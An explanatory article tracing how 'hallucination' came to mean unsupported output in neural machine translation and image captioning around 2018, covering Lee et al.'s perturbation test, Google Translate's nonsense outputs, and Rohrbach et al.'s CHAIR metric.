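# Hallucination in neural machine translation and image captioning around 2018

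## What "hallucination" meant before 2018, and how neural models write text

In research on text generation, a hallucination is output that the model's input does not support. Most people now know the word as a term for a false statement that a chatbot makes with confidence. To identify a hallucination in the older sense, a judge compares the output with the input, such as a sentence to translate or a photograph to caption, and can ignore outside facts. In 2018 Katherine Lee and colleagues used the word for translations with no connection to the source sentence, and Anna Rohrbach and colleagues used it for objects that a caption names but the image does not contain.

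### Faithful to the source, true of the world

Researchers use the words faithfulness and factuality to distinguish the two senses. An output is faithful if its source supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. Suppose a German source sentence means "The train to Hamburg leaves at nine", and the English output reads "Hamburg lies on the river Elbe". The output is true but still a hallucination, because the source contains nothing about a river. An output can also be faithful but false. If the German author wrongly calls Hamburg the capital of Germany, a faithful translation repeats the mistake, and one that changes the city to Berlin is unfaithful.

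*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines faithfulness and factuality in much this way and treats faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination. It also notes that some researchers took the source as the "fact", which made the two words mean the same thing. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the two standards conflict. A model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on answering questions without a supplied document might call it correct.

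Ji and colleagues offer an explanation, in retrospect, for why researchers chose a word from psychology. They quote a definition of a hallucination as a percept that a waking person has "in the absence of an appropriate stimulus". Hallucinated text likewise seems to rest on something real, and readers find it hard to spot at first glance. The analogy arguably suits the older sense of the word better than the newer one. A translation system has a stimulus, its source sentence, and anyone who reads both languages can see that the output does not correspond to it. It is much less clear what the missing stimulus would be when a chatbot answers from what it learned in training.

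The two standards met in work on summarization, where a good writer often adds background that the document lacks. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, took 500 BBC articles, each with one-sentence summaries by four neural systems and by a journalist. Three annotators judged each of the 2,500 pairs and marked every stretch of words that the article did not support. The study sorted these stretches by where their content came from:

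- An **intrinsic hallucination** misuses material from the document. One system described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London, when the article mentions him as a likely rival for the post.
- An **extrinsic hallucination** brings in material from outside the document. One system gave the politician Zac Goldsmith the first name "Nigel". Another added the year 2016 to the mayoral election, which was correct, and which the journalist's summary also contained.

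Hallucinations appeared in more than 70% of the summaries. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. Maynez and colleagues argued that an addition is acceptable if it is factual given the document and background knowledge, but conceded that the field had no consensus on this. The 90% figure may also help explain how the two senses of "hallucination" blurred. On this evidence, an addition from outside the document was nearly always false, so a person who used one word for both faults would seldom have been wrong.

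Ji and colleagues later defined the two types slightly differently. Under their definition, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one cannot be confirmed or refuted from the source. Their translation example starts from a Chinese sentence meaning that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday. "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" is intrinsic, and "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend" is extrinsic. The difference affects borderline cases such as "former London mayor", which Maynez and colleagues objected to because it was not supported by the article. Under the later definition, that would make it extrinsic.

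By July 2021 the newer sense of "hallucination", defined by factual accuracy alone and without reference to a source, was in print. Facebook AI Research's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021), the announcement of a chatbot, said that earlier models "hallucinate knowledge", meaning that they "confidently state information that isn't correct". The remedy, however, was to supply a source. The new chatbot searched the internet and placed what it found ahead of the conversation before composing a reply, and the company reported that hallucinations fell from 9.1% to 3.0%.

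The 2022 survey falls between the two senses. It generally defines hallucination as text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", but for systems that answer questions without a source document, Ji and colleagues treat world knowledge as the source, so being unfaithful to the source means being false. Liu and colleagues observe this broadening in the survey and in many later works. Translation researchers have kept the narrower sense for longer. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) still gives unfaithfulness to the source text as the traditional definition in its field, but widens it for general-purpose language models, which can fail at translation in ways that older systems did not, for instance by refusing to translate.

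### How an encoder-decoder model produces a sentence

Hallucination is easy to understand from how the translation and captioning systems of this period generated text. They used encoder-decoder models, also known as sequence-to-sequence models. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) called the attention-based version "now standard". An encoder-decoder model is a neural network in two parts. The encoder turns the source x into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The decoder then generates the output y one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the output so far. The system picks a token, appends it to the output and repeats the step until it picks a special token that marks the end.

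The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities at the individual steps:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here yₜ is the token at step t. The training data consists of many sources paired with texts that people wrote for them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network so that it assigns a higher probability to each correct next token.

Attention gives the decoder access to the source. At every step it assigns a weight to each part of the source, and the decoder uses the weighted combination. A translation system can therefore draw mainly on the German verb when it is about to produce the English one. The formula does not specify how to choose a token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step. Beam search keeps several partial outputs, for example five, extends all of them, and at the end returns the one with the best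 total score. It can therefore recover when a likely first word leads to a poor output.

Each factor in the product depends on two things, the earlier output tokens and the source. Take the train to Hamburg again, and suppose the output so far is "The train leaves at". Those four words alone make a time of day very likely and a verb very unlikely. Only the source can settle that the time is nine. With the source in play the model might give "nine" a probability of 0.9; without it, "nine" might get 0.1 and "noon" slightly more. (The numbers are invented.)

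As the dependence on x weakens, each factor approaches p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). That is the formula for a plain language model, a network that predicts the next token from the preceding ones and has no source. The decoder still completes the sentence in good English, perhaps with "noon", but it is guided by the language prior, the model's estimate of what comes next based on word patterns alone. If x had no influence, greedy decoding would return the same sentence for every input. If x had a little influence, the source might guide the first few words and the language prior the rest.

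A network can write fluently with no source. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) trained networks to predict the next character in a file of text, then generated new text by feeding each chosen character back in as input. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, which it needs because the current character is not enough to predict the next one. In "hello", for example, the first "l" should lead to another "l" and the second to an "o". After a few hours of training on the works of Shakespeare, one network produced speeches laid out as a play, with plausible speakers' names. Another, trained on Wikipedia, opened and closed its brackets correctly. The text made little sense, but these were small models that had to learn spelling from scratch.

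Translation researchers score fluency, or how well a translation reads, separately from adequacy, or how far it conveys what the source means. *Context Gates for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) reports that adequacy is related to the information a system takes from the source, and fluency to the information it takes from its own earlier output. It proposes a gate that adjusts the balance between the two kinds of information as the translation proceeds. Maynez and colleagues similarly argued that a summarization model whose decoder is poorly informed about the document will behave more like an open-ended language model and be prone to extrinsic hallucination. They added that training offers limited protection, because a model trained to give the reference text a high probability is not necessarily rewarded for being faithful.

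The usual automatic score of the time did not separate fluency from adequacy. BLEU counts how many words and short word sequences an output shares with a reference text that a person wrote. Wiseman and colleagues, whose systems wrote reports of basketball games from tables of statistics, found that it mainly rewards fluent text. To check the content, they built a program that extracts statements such as "this player scored 27 points" from a report and looks for them in the table. On the development data they compared their best neural system with a simple program that fills numbers into fixed sentences:

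| Reports written by | BLEU | Extracted statements that match the table |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentences | 6.87 | 99% |
| Best neural system | 14.46 | 71% |
| Journalists | 100 (they are the reference) | 92% |

The extraction program also makes mistakes, which is presumably part of why the journalists score below 100%. Still, the neural system's BLEU score was twice that of a program that almost never departed from the data, so a researcher who looked only at BLEU would have missed the problem.

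### The word before 2018

In its early technical uses, "hallucination" meant something desirable. *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* (Mjolsness, 1986) describes a network designed to generate fingerprint-like patterns of stripes in order to clean up noisy prints. If the network's stable states are noiseless fingerprints, then given a noisy print, it should produce the corresponding clean one.

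The better-known case is face hallucination, the sharpening of small, blurred pictures of faces. In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (1999) set out to enlarge the tiny faces in surveillance footage, and reported images with 16 to 64 times as many pixels. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated," they wrote. For each position in the blurred face, their algorithm finds the training face that matches best there and takes its fine detail. It then solves for a sharp image consistent with both that detail and the blurred original. In the conference version, *Hallucinating Faces* (2000), they pointed with satisfaction to eyebrows and lips that the algorithm had recovered from little evidence in the input.

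This resembles the later problem, since in both a learned expectation fills in what the input leaves out. Baker and Kanade found that filling in detail this way does harm when the input is not a face. On a set of miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, their algorithm did worse than ordinary interpolation, which uses no knowledge of faces. On faces, though, the algorithm was meant to add detail consistent with the blurred original, whereas a translation system should not add details that its source left out.

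The word entered machine translation well before neural networks took over the field. Deng and Byrne (2005), in *HMM Word and Phrase Alignment for Statistical Machine Translation*, worked on alignment, the task of deciding which words in a translation correspond to which words in the original. Their model divides the target sentence into phrases v₁, v₂ and so on, and assumes that one source word generates each phrase. Some phrases in real translations have no counterpart in the original, so the model also contains an empty source word, NULL. A "binary hallucination sequence" keeps track of which is which:

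- hₖ = 0 means that NULL generates the phrase vₖ.
- hₖ = 1 means that an actual source word generates vₖ.

Zero therefore marks the hallucinated phrase, which is somewhat confusing. Each phrase has a fixed probability, p₀, of coming from NULL, regardless of the phrases before it.

This use is the closest before 2017 to the 2018 sense, because it refers to words in the target language that correspond to nothing in the source. But Deng and Byrne did not use the word to name an error. They were modelling existing translations, where inserted phrases were normal and a good model had to allow for them.

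Karpathy used the word casually. His network generated Wikipedia-like text that included a link to a yahoo.com page, and he told readers that the address did not exist: "the model just hallucinated it." Further down, he captioned a page of fake mathematics "More hallucinated algebraic geometry". The network had no source text that its output was supposed to match. The link was wrong because the address did not exist, and in that respect his 2015 blog post is closer to the 2020s chatbot sense of "hallucination" than the 2018 papers are.

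Two years later, Wiseman and colleagues used the word for a fault in a system that did have a source. One of their generated reports describes a game between the Utah Jazz and the Houston Rockets, played in Salt Lake City, and states that the Rockets secured the victory "in front of their home crowd". The phrase is common in sports writing, so the language model presumably rated it as likely. It was also wrong, and nothing in the table supported it. The example is therefore neither factual nor faithful to the source, so it fits a definition of hallucination based on either one.

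They also used the word narrowly, applying it only to the invented circumstance. The same report swaps the teams' win-loss records, which they called a copying mistake, and has the Rockets out-rebounding the Rockets, which they called a semantic error. Five years later, in their 2022 survey, Ji and colleagues counted a similar error as a hallucination. They illustrate intrinsic hallucination with a basketball report that gives the Rockets' record as 18-4 when the table has 18-5.

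Others studied the same fault under different names. *Faithful to the Original* (2017), a paper on summarization, uses the terms "the faithfulness problem" and "fake summaries". Its method reduced fake summaries by 80% on a standard collection of news text. Later accounts disagree about where the word "hallucination" came from. Ji and colleagues trace its first appearance in computer vision to Baker and Kanade, although Mjolsness had used it in the title of his thesis more than a decade earlier. Liu and colleagues credit the original notion to Lee and colleagues' work on translation. It is unclear whether any of these researchers took the word from another, and since it is an ordinary English word, several may have chosen it independently.

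## Translations unconnected to the source: Google Translate and Lee et al., 2018

### Google Translate and meaningless input

Google moved its translation service to an encoder-decoder network in the years before 2018, and users soon found that typing nonsense into it could produce translations unconnected to the input. The linguist Mark Liberman posted examples in April 2017 in *What a tangled web they weave*, on the blog Language Log. The input was a meaningless fragment of Japanese script, repeated more and more times. The first results were "Juice" and "News". Longer inputs gave strings of syllables, and then sentences such as "It is a good thing to see and do." Liberman called these outputs "recursively induced hallucinations", well over a year before Lee and colleagues presented their paper.

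The linguist Geoffrey Pullum pressed his fellow linguist Mark Liberman for an explanation, because he thought the public would mistake these outputs for the ordinary errors of a human translator, such as choosing the wrong sense of a word or missing an idiom. Google Translate had turned 18 to 24 repetitions of a two-character Thai sequence into "This is how it is supposed to be", then switched to something else at 25. Liberman replied in the Language Log post *Electric sheep* that Google's network was recurrent, like the ones Karpathy had trained to imitate Shakespeare, and could likewise produce text that resembled its training data. He thought input far outside the training data was the most likely trigger, but warned readers not to assume that normal-looking sentences were safe.

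In February 2018, a reader who signs as ktschwarz described an experiment in a comment on another post, Language Log's *Easy going crazy* (2018). The reader deleted consonants from an English sentence until it was unreadable, then asked Google Translate for French and German versions. The French was grammatical, with a correct subjunctive, and was about knowing what one has to do, while the German was about finding an oasis of peace and relaxation. Two translations of the same text should roughly agree, but these had nothing in common, so their content probably came mostly from what the system had learned about French and German sentences, and very little from the input.

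By June 2018, a YouTube video of Google Translate's hallucinations had more than 1.2 million views, and Liberman linked to it in Language Log's *More Google Translate hallucinations on YouTube* (2018). He noted that older examples often stopped working, and attributed this to continued training changing the pattern of hallucinations. He saw no sign that Google had taught the system to detect nonsense.

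The story reached a wider public in July, when Jon Christian of Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported what Google Translate produced when the word "dog" was typed 19 times and translated from Maori into English. The output began, roughly, with the Doomsday Clock at three minutes to twelve and went on to mention "the end times and Jesus' return". Repeating "ag" and translating it from Somali produced a mention of the "sons of Gershon". Some people on Twitter blamed demons, and some on Reddit suspected that Google was drawing on private messages, which a Google spokesman denied. He said that the outputs simply came from "inputting nonsense into the system, to which nonsense is generated". The Doomsday Clock translation disappeared from Google Translate after Motherboard sent the company an example.

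Sean Colbath, who worked on machine translation at BBN Technologies, pointed out that the strangest results came from languages with relatively little translated text. He suggested that the religious content might come from the Bible, which Google could have used as training material for those languages because it has been translated into so many. Alexander Rush of Harvard agreed that this could explain some of the outputs, and several of the Somali ones do resemble passages in Exodus and Numbers. Google declined to say whether it trained on religious texts, so the explanation is unconfirmed. It also can't account for the mention of the Doomsday Clock, which dates from 1947.

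Rush, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on basketball reports, used the same word as that paper, saying that the system can "hallucinate" when given nonsense. He explained that it is trained almost entirely on human language and learns to produce human language whatever the input. For a very unusual input, its best output will be "something still fluent, but not at all connected to the input". This is a better description than Google's, since the prophecy was strange but perfectly readable.

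### Adding one token to a sentence

In its reply, Google blamed the input. Later that year, Lee, Firat, Agarwal and colleagues, working with Google, found that a nearly normal sentence could also produce a translation "completely untethered from the source material". They named such translations hallucinations in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), which they submitted in September and presented on 8 December at IRASL, a workshop on interpretability and robustness at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in Montréal.

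Their test looks for small changes to a source sentence that wreck its translation. *Hallucination*, an online guide to the paper, gives the steps, which the researchers applied to a standard German-to-English test set from 2016:

1. Translate each sentence and score the output against a reference translation, using an adjusted form of BLEU. Discard the sentence if the score is 0.09 or lower.
2. Insert one token into the German sentence. It may be one of the 100 most common tokens, one of the 100 least common, one of 100 drawn at random from the rest, or a punctuation mark. It goes at the beginning, at the end, in the second-to-last position or somewhere random in the middle.
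3. Translate the altered sentence.
4. Compare the new output with the old one. If the adjusted BLEU score is 0.01 or lower, count a hallucination.

The adjustment to BLEU matters because the usual version works badly on single sentences. It gives equal weight to matching sequences of one, two, three and four words, and in its plain form a sentence that shares no four-word sequence with the reference scores zero, however many words match. Lee and colleagues ignored the longer sequences, and gave single words a weight of 1.0 and pairs a weight of 0.8. If the weights enter the formula in the usual way, as exponents, the score is

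adjusted BLEU = B × p₁ × p₂^0.8

Here p₁ is the share of the output's words that also appear in the comparison text, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and B is a penalty for outputs that are too short. Suppose the output is "The train to Hamburg leaves at nine" and the reference has "departs" instead of "leaves". Six of the seven words and four of the six pairs match, so the score is about 0.62. The threshold for an acceptable translation is low, since an output that shares 40% of its words and 15% of its pairs with the reference scores just under 0.09. An output counts as a hallucination only if it shares very little with the earlier output. Sharing 10% of the words and 5% of the pairs gives a score of about 0.009.

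The outputs that failed the test fell into four kinds:

- grammatical English that had nothing to do with the source;
- ungrammatical text that kept repeating itself;
- text that stayed largely in German;
- text that jumped to the end of the sequence.

The main system in the study was similar to Google's but smaller, with one recurrent layer in the encoder and two in the decoder, compared with the eight of each that Google described in 2016. With greedy decoding, the researchers could produce a hallucination from 73% of the test sentences. Beam search reduced the figure to 48%, and a larger vocabulary of word pieces also helped significantly.

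Lee et al. also tested a tiny Transformer, a newer encoder-decoder design that relies on attention and has no recurrence. It hallucinated about 15% of the time, far less often than the recurrent models, although its BLEU score was slightly lower. This suggests that recurrence makes the problem worse, but the evidence is weak because the models were small and differed in several ways.

It is less clear where in the sentence an extra token causes the most hallucinations. The online guide contradicts itself, reporting first that insertions at the beginning caused the fewest hallucinations and later that a common token at the beginning is the most reliable trigger. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) also treats the beginning as the most reliable place to insert a token.

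A later experiment supports Lee et al. on position, but not on the type of token. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) took 200 Romanian sentences that a system translated well and inserted either a placeholder for an unknown word or the very common token "e". The placeholder did the most harm near the beginning of a sentence, and the harm decreased the later it appeared. It was also more likely than "e" to cause hallucinations. A system for Estonian was much less affected by the same placeholder, so vulnerabilities may differ from one model to another.

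### What the 73% measures

The 73% figure does not mean that the system failed on 73% of ordinary sentences. It measures how often a search for a failure succeeded, and the search was long. If the researchers tried all 300 sampled tokens in all four positions, each sentence had 1,200 chances to fail, before counting punctuation. Suppose each insertion had the same independent probability r of causing a hallucination. The share of sentences with at least one would then be

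1 − (1 − r)^1200

and this reaches 73% when r is only about 0.0011, or one insertion in 900. In reality some sentences are surely more fragile than others, so this is not an estimate of the true rate. It does show that a high percentage of breakable sentences is compatible with a low risk from any one stray token.

Later researchers call this type of failure hallucination under perturbation, to distinguish it from a bad translation of an unaltered sentence. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) notes that several earlier studies created hallucinations artificially because they are rare and hard to observe in clean data. Lee and colleagues argued that hallucinations disturb users' trust and are "easy to find with a simple search". In a passage that Pearson quotes in *Why “Hallucination”?* (2024), they added that even occasional hallucinations may give a user "a false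 sense of confidence in a very incorrect translation".

The test also doesn't quite match the definition of a hallucination as output unconnected to the source, because its decisive step compares two English outputs without checking either against the German source. It can therefore miss hallucinations and also count outputs that aren't hallucinations. For example, if the first output is "Thank you" and the second is "Many thanks", they share no words, and the test counts a hallucination. Output left in German also scores close to zero, even when it copies the source word for word and so isn't "untethered" from it.

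The test misses other hallucinations. Fluent English about an unrelated subject may share enough phrases like "of the" with the first output to score above 0.01, and a translation with one invented clause will easily do so. If the system hallucinates on the original sentence, the first step discards that sentence because it was translated poorly, so the test excludes many of the cases that would matter most to a user.

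The cut-offs are also a matter of choice. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) adapted the procedure to require at least 20 BLEU points for the original translation and at most 3 for the altered one. Lee and colleagues would have got a different percentage with different cut-offs, so the comparisons between their own models are more informative than the 73%.

### Attention, stability and attempted remedies

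Lee and colleagues also examined the networks as they hallucinated, and found characteristic signs in the attention matrix and in measures of the decoder's stability. An attention matrix is a table of the decoder's attention weights, with a row for each output token. In a good translation of the sentence about the Hamburg train, much of the weight in the row for "nine" should fall on the German "neun". When the output is unconnected to the source, this correspondence should break down.

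Attention weights only indirectly show what influences an output, but a more direct measurement supports the same conclusion. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* estimated how much each source token contributed to the output and found that the model largely ignored the source during hallucinations. The study triggered these hallucinations differently, by putting an unknown-word token at the start of the output, but the finding still fits the idea that a decoder without guidance from the source falls back on its language prior.

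A recurrent decoder is stable if a slight change in its internal state fades over the following steps, and unstable if the change grows. In an unstable decoder, one extra token in the source could lead to a completely different translation, as each wrong word would help to produce the next. Lee and colleagues suspected that something like this caused hallucinations.

If decoder instability causes hallucinations, a more stable decoder should hallucinate less. Lee et al. tried two modifications based on this idea. One tied the decoder's initial state to the encoder's last step, and the other replaced the recurrent cells with a "chaos-free" type, which cannot amplify small differences chaotically. The chaos-free network hallucinated significantly more. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, although replacing the cells changes more than the network's stability. Raunak and colleagues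 described attempts to reduce hallucinations by addressing decoder instability as inconclusive, and proposed an explanation based on memorized training examples instead.

The researchers also tried standard methods for keeping a network from fitting its training data too closely. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and L2 regularization penalizes large weights. Data augmentation, in which they doubled the training set by adding an altered copy of every sentence, produced the fewest hallucinations of any method. However, it mainly protected the network against the types of token, and the positions, that had appeared in training. A developer who used this method would have to anticipate inputs as unlikely as the word "dog" typed 19 times.

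### Why researchers called it hallucination

Lee and colleagues called these translations hallucinations because the output is untethered from the input. Two further reasons seem plausible, though both are inferences. The first is that the output resembles perception without a stimulus, a comparison that Ji and colleagues later drew. The Maori prophecy, for example, is detailed and coherent, but nothing in the input corresponds to it.

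The second is that "mistranslation" implies that the system translated something. A commenter on Language Log's *AI hallucinations* (2018) gave the example of an ordinary Hungarian phrase for 60 decagrams of beef shin, which Google Translate rendered as "60 dkg beetle bark". The commenter called this a hallucination, but it would not meet Lee and colleagues' definition. The quantity is right, and an editor could fix the phrase by correcting the noun. An editor could not fix the prophecy this way, because no part of it translates any part of the source. Pullum made much the same distinction in 2017 when he objected to comparisons with a human translator's mistakes.

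Liberman had already used the word for these outputs in 2017, and Rush used it in the summer of 2018. Lee and colleagues may have picked it up from such discussions or chosen it on their own.

Pearson quotes a much earlier, critical use of the word, in a 1982 report by John Tait about FRUMP, a program that analysed texts by matching them to its expectations. Tait complained of a "hallucination of matches", in which the program found matches "regardless of what the input text actually says". He thought it would be better for such a program to produce no analysis and report that it could not process the text. Tait was describing errors in analysing text, whereas Lee and colleagues were describing errors in generating it, but in both cases the result was unconnected to the input.

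In March 2018 *Wired* used the word "hallucination" in another sense. Simonite (2018), in *AI Has a Hallucination Problem That's Proving Tough to Fix*, described adversarial attacks, in which someone repeatedly makes subtle changes to an image, text or audio until a system is fooled into "perceiving things that aren't there". He focused on machine vision, including its use in self-driving cars. Lee and colleagues also altered inputs, but they inserted ordinary tokens from a fixed list and used "hallucination" for the resulting translations that were unconnected to the source. In *Wired*'s sense, an image classifier that mistakes one object for another would be hallucinating even though it produces no text. Liberman responded that no such careful attack was necessary with Google Translate, since random strings of vowels were enough.

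A common objection to the term "hallucination" is that a text generator perceives nothing and so cannot misperceive. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, whose argument Pearson discusses, add that the word wrongly suggests a system that normally sees the world as it is. They were writing about chatbots. The word has a different weakness when applied to the translation systems of 2018, because some of their errors, such as repeating words in a loop or leaving a sentence in German, are not much like seeing something absent.

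Lee and colleagues defined hallucination as output unconnected to the source, so using the term requires no theory of what a machine perceives. Both a loop of repeated words and a prophecy can meet this definition, but that doesn't make them the same fault. Later translation researchers gave the repetitive outputs their own name, oscillatory hallucinations.

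## Objects that are not in the picture: Rohrbach et al. and the CHAIR metric

A captioning system can describe a photograph well and still name an object that isn't in it. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, called this error object hallucination and argued that the usual caption scores often missed it. Those scores, such as CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE, compare a caption with captions that people wrote for the same image. Wrong words lower all three scores, but a caption that names an absent object can still score highly if enough of its other words are right.

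The error matters most to people who can't check the caption against the image. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of visually impaired users, some of whom wanted captions to cover as much as possible, while others cared more about correctness. Human judges in a contest for describing film clips also valued correctness over specific detail.

### How CHAIR works

CHAIR, or Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, compares the objects in a caption with the objects in the image. It has one version for individual objects (i for "instance") and one for whole captions (s for "sentence"):

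CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with a hallucinated object ÷ all captions

Lower is better for both, and researchers usually give them as percentages.

The images come from MSCOCO, a large collection of photographs that people have captioned and in which they have outlined objects. CHAIR covers only 80 types of object. A program splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular and looks each word up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. It treats two-word names separately, so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog.

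To decide what is in the image, the program combines the outlined objects with any objects mentioned in the human captions, because each list has gaps. MSCOCO's annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables, and people call all of them "table". With the outlines alone, the program would wrongly flag a caption that mentions a coffee table. The human captions fill this gap, but their writers often leave out things that are plainly in the picture. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either list alone gave hallucination rates that were too high.

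Rohrbach et al. open with a photograph that shows a woman on the phone and no bench. Neural Baby Talk (NBT), a system that builds its sentences around the output of an object detector, generated the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". Another system, TopDown, generated "A woman is talking on a cell phone".

| Caption | CIDEr | METEOR | SPICE | CHAIRᵢ | CHAIRₛ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
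| With the bench | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Without the bench | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The NBT caption mentions a person, a cell phone and a bench. One of these three objects is not in the image, so CHAIRᵢ is 0.33, and since the only caption contains an error, CHAIRₛ is 1. CIDEr and SPICE give the wrong caption a much higher score than the correct one, perhaps because some of the human captions also mention that the woman is sitting. METEOR gives the correct caption a slightly higher score.

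### Better scores, more hallucinations

On the standard MSCOCO test set, the share of captions containing a hallucinated object ranged from 7.4% for NBT to 17.7% for the worst model. Models with better CIDEr scores generally hallucinated less, but this pattern did not hold for models trained to maximize CIDEr itself.

An alternative to normal word-by-word training, called self-critical training, uses reinforcement learning to raise the CIDEr score of the whole caption. Rohrbach and colleagues compared the two methods on five models:

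| Model | CIDEr, normal training | CIDEr, self-critical | CHAIRₛ, normal training | CHAIRₛ, self-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

CIDEr scores rose for every model. The hallucination rate fell slightly for FC, a simple model without attention, but rose for all three models with attention. A developer choosing by CIDEr score would have picked the version of TopDown that hallucinated in 60% more captions. Rohrbach and colleagues suspected that CIDEr penalizes absent objects too lightly, so a model can gain more from guessing a likely object than it loses when the guess is wrong.

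Another training method had the opposite effect. It trains the captioning model against a second network that learns to distinguish generated captions from human ones. CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3, but CHAIRₛ fell from 10.7% to 8.2%. People seldom mention objects that aren't there, so an absent object probably helps the second network identify a generated caption.

The models hallucinated more on unfamiliar scenes. In one split of MSCOCO, the pairs of objects in the test captions never occur together in the training captions. TopDown's rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3% on this test set, and FC's from 15.4% to 21.3%. NBT seemed to improve, to 6.2%, but its object detector had been trained on the test images, so the comparison isn't fair.

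### Guessing from the sentence

The hallucinated objects usually suited the scene. Furniture made up 20% to 50% of them, and nearly every model hallucinated a dining table more often than anything else, typically after the words "sitting" or "top". When an image showed a cat, the models tended to mention a laptop that wasn't there. The hallucinated object was on average the sixth word in a sentence of about nine, which suggests that the earlier words may have prompted it.

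Rohrbach and colleagues devised two measures to separate errors of vision from errors of language. Image consistency is P(w | I), the probability that a separate network assigns to the object w given only the image I. Language consistency is 1/R(w), where R(w) is the rank of the word in the predictions of a language model given only the preceding words. A hallucinated word ranked first scores 1, and one ranked tenth scores 0.1.

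For example, one system generated the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for an image with no fork. Given the words before "fork", the language model's top predictions for the next word were "fork", "spoon" and "bowl". The image network's top predictions were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The fork therefore probably came from the language prior.

Among several versions of TopDown, the ones that hallucinated more made errors more like the language model's and less like the image network's. FC's errors resembled the language model's early in training and the image network's later, so it seems to have learned to write fluently before it learned to use the picture.

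The researchers made these versions of TopDown by removing its components one at a time. The full model hallucinated in 10.8% of captions. Replacing attention with a plain average over the image raised this to 14.2%. Removing the spatial features, which record what is where in the image, raised it to 25.7%. (The full TopDown scored 8.4% in the main comparison, so these rates are comparable only with one another.) Much of the advantage of attention models therefore came from their access to spatial features, and less from attention itself.

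A hallucinated object can also change the rest of the caption. To measure this, Rohrbach and colleagues ran TopDown with greedy decoding, then ran it again while preventing it from naming any object absent from the image. The two captions were identical until the first hallucination, and the words after it differed 47.3% of the time. In some cases one absent object led to another, as when "dog" led to "frisbee".

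Rohrbach et al. also tested whether CHAIR helps to predict which captions people like. Three annotators rated each of five captions for 500 images, on a scale from 1 to 5. CIDEr's correlation with these ratings was 0.282, and adding 1 − CHAIRᵢ to the CIDEr score raised it to 0.322. The same addition raised METEOR's correlation from 0.269 to 0.304 and SPICE's from 0.248 to 0.281. CHAIR supplies some information that the other scores lack, but the gains are modest and even the combined scores correlate only weakly with human judgment.

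### One wrong object in a sound caption

Lee and colleagues used "hallucination" for a translation with no connection to its source. The bench caption would not qualify, since the woman and the phone are both in the photograph and deleting the last five words would correct the sentence. In captioning, the word applies to a single object, even when the rest of the sentence is accurate.

The rates also measure different things. Lee and colleagues searched for an inserted token that would break a translation, whereas Rohrbach and colleagues ran their models on ordinary photographs without trying to cause errors. A CHAIRₛ of 8.4% means that about one caption in twelve named an absent object.

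A caption is also a claim about something seen, so the comparison with human hallucination is more natural here than in translation. A system that reports a nonexistent bench resembles a person who sees one. Because a photograph records part of the world, an unfaithful caption is usually false as well, but the woman might really be sitting on a bench that the photograph cuts off. Ji and colleagues would call the mention of that bench an extrinsic object hallucination, because the image doesn't show whether the bench is there. CHAIR counts extrinsic and intrinsic hallucinations in the same way.

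### CHAIR scores for newer models

Researchers still use CHAIR, now mostly on vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a large language model and can follow written instructions. A common procedure is to take 500 MSCOCO images, ask for a detailed description of each, and allow up to 512 tokens. Jeong, Choi and Yu (2026), in *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, tested 11 models this way, as a baseline for a method of reducing hallucination. These are five of them, with the number of parameters in billions at the end of each name:

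| Model | CHAIRₛ | CHAIRᵢ | Objects in the images that the model named |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.6% | 15.6% | 77.3% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 31.2% | 8.2% | 70.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53.0% | 9.5% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.6% | 9.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 59.4% | 10.9% | 75.3% |

*Beyond Logits* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a CHAIRₛ of 23.2% and a CHAIRᵢ of 8.4% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, though the model named only 47.2% of the objects present. Both studies test methods that need access to a model's internals, so their figures cover open models and not the leading commercial ones.

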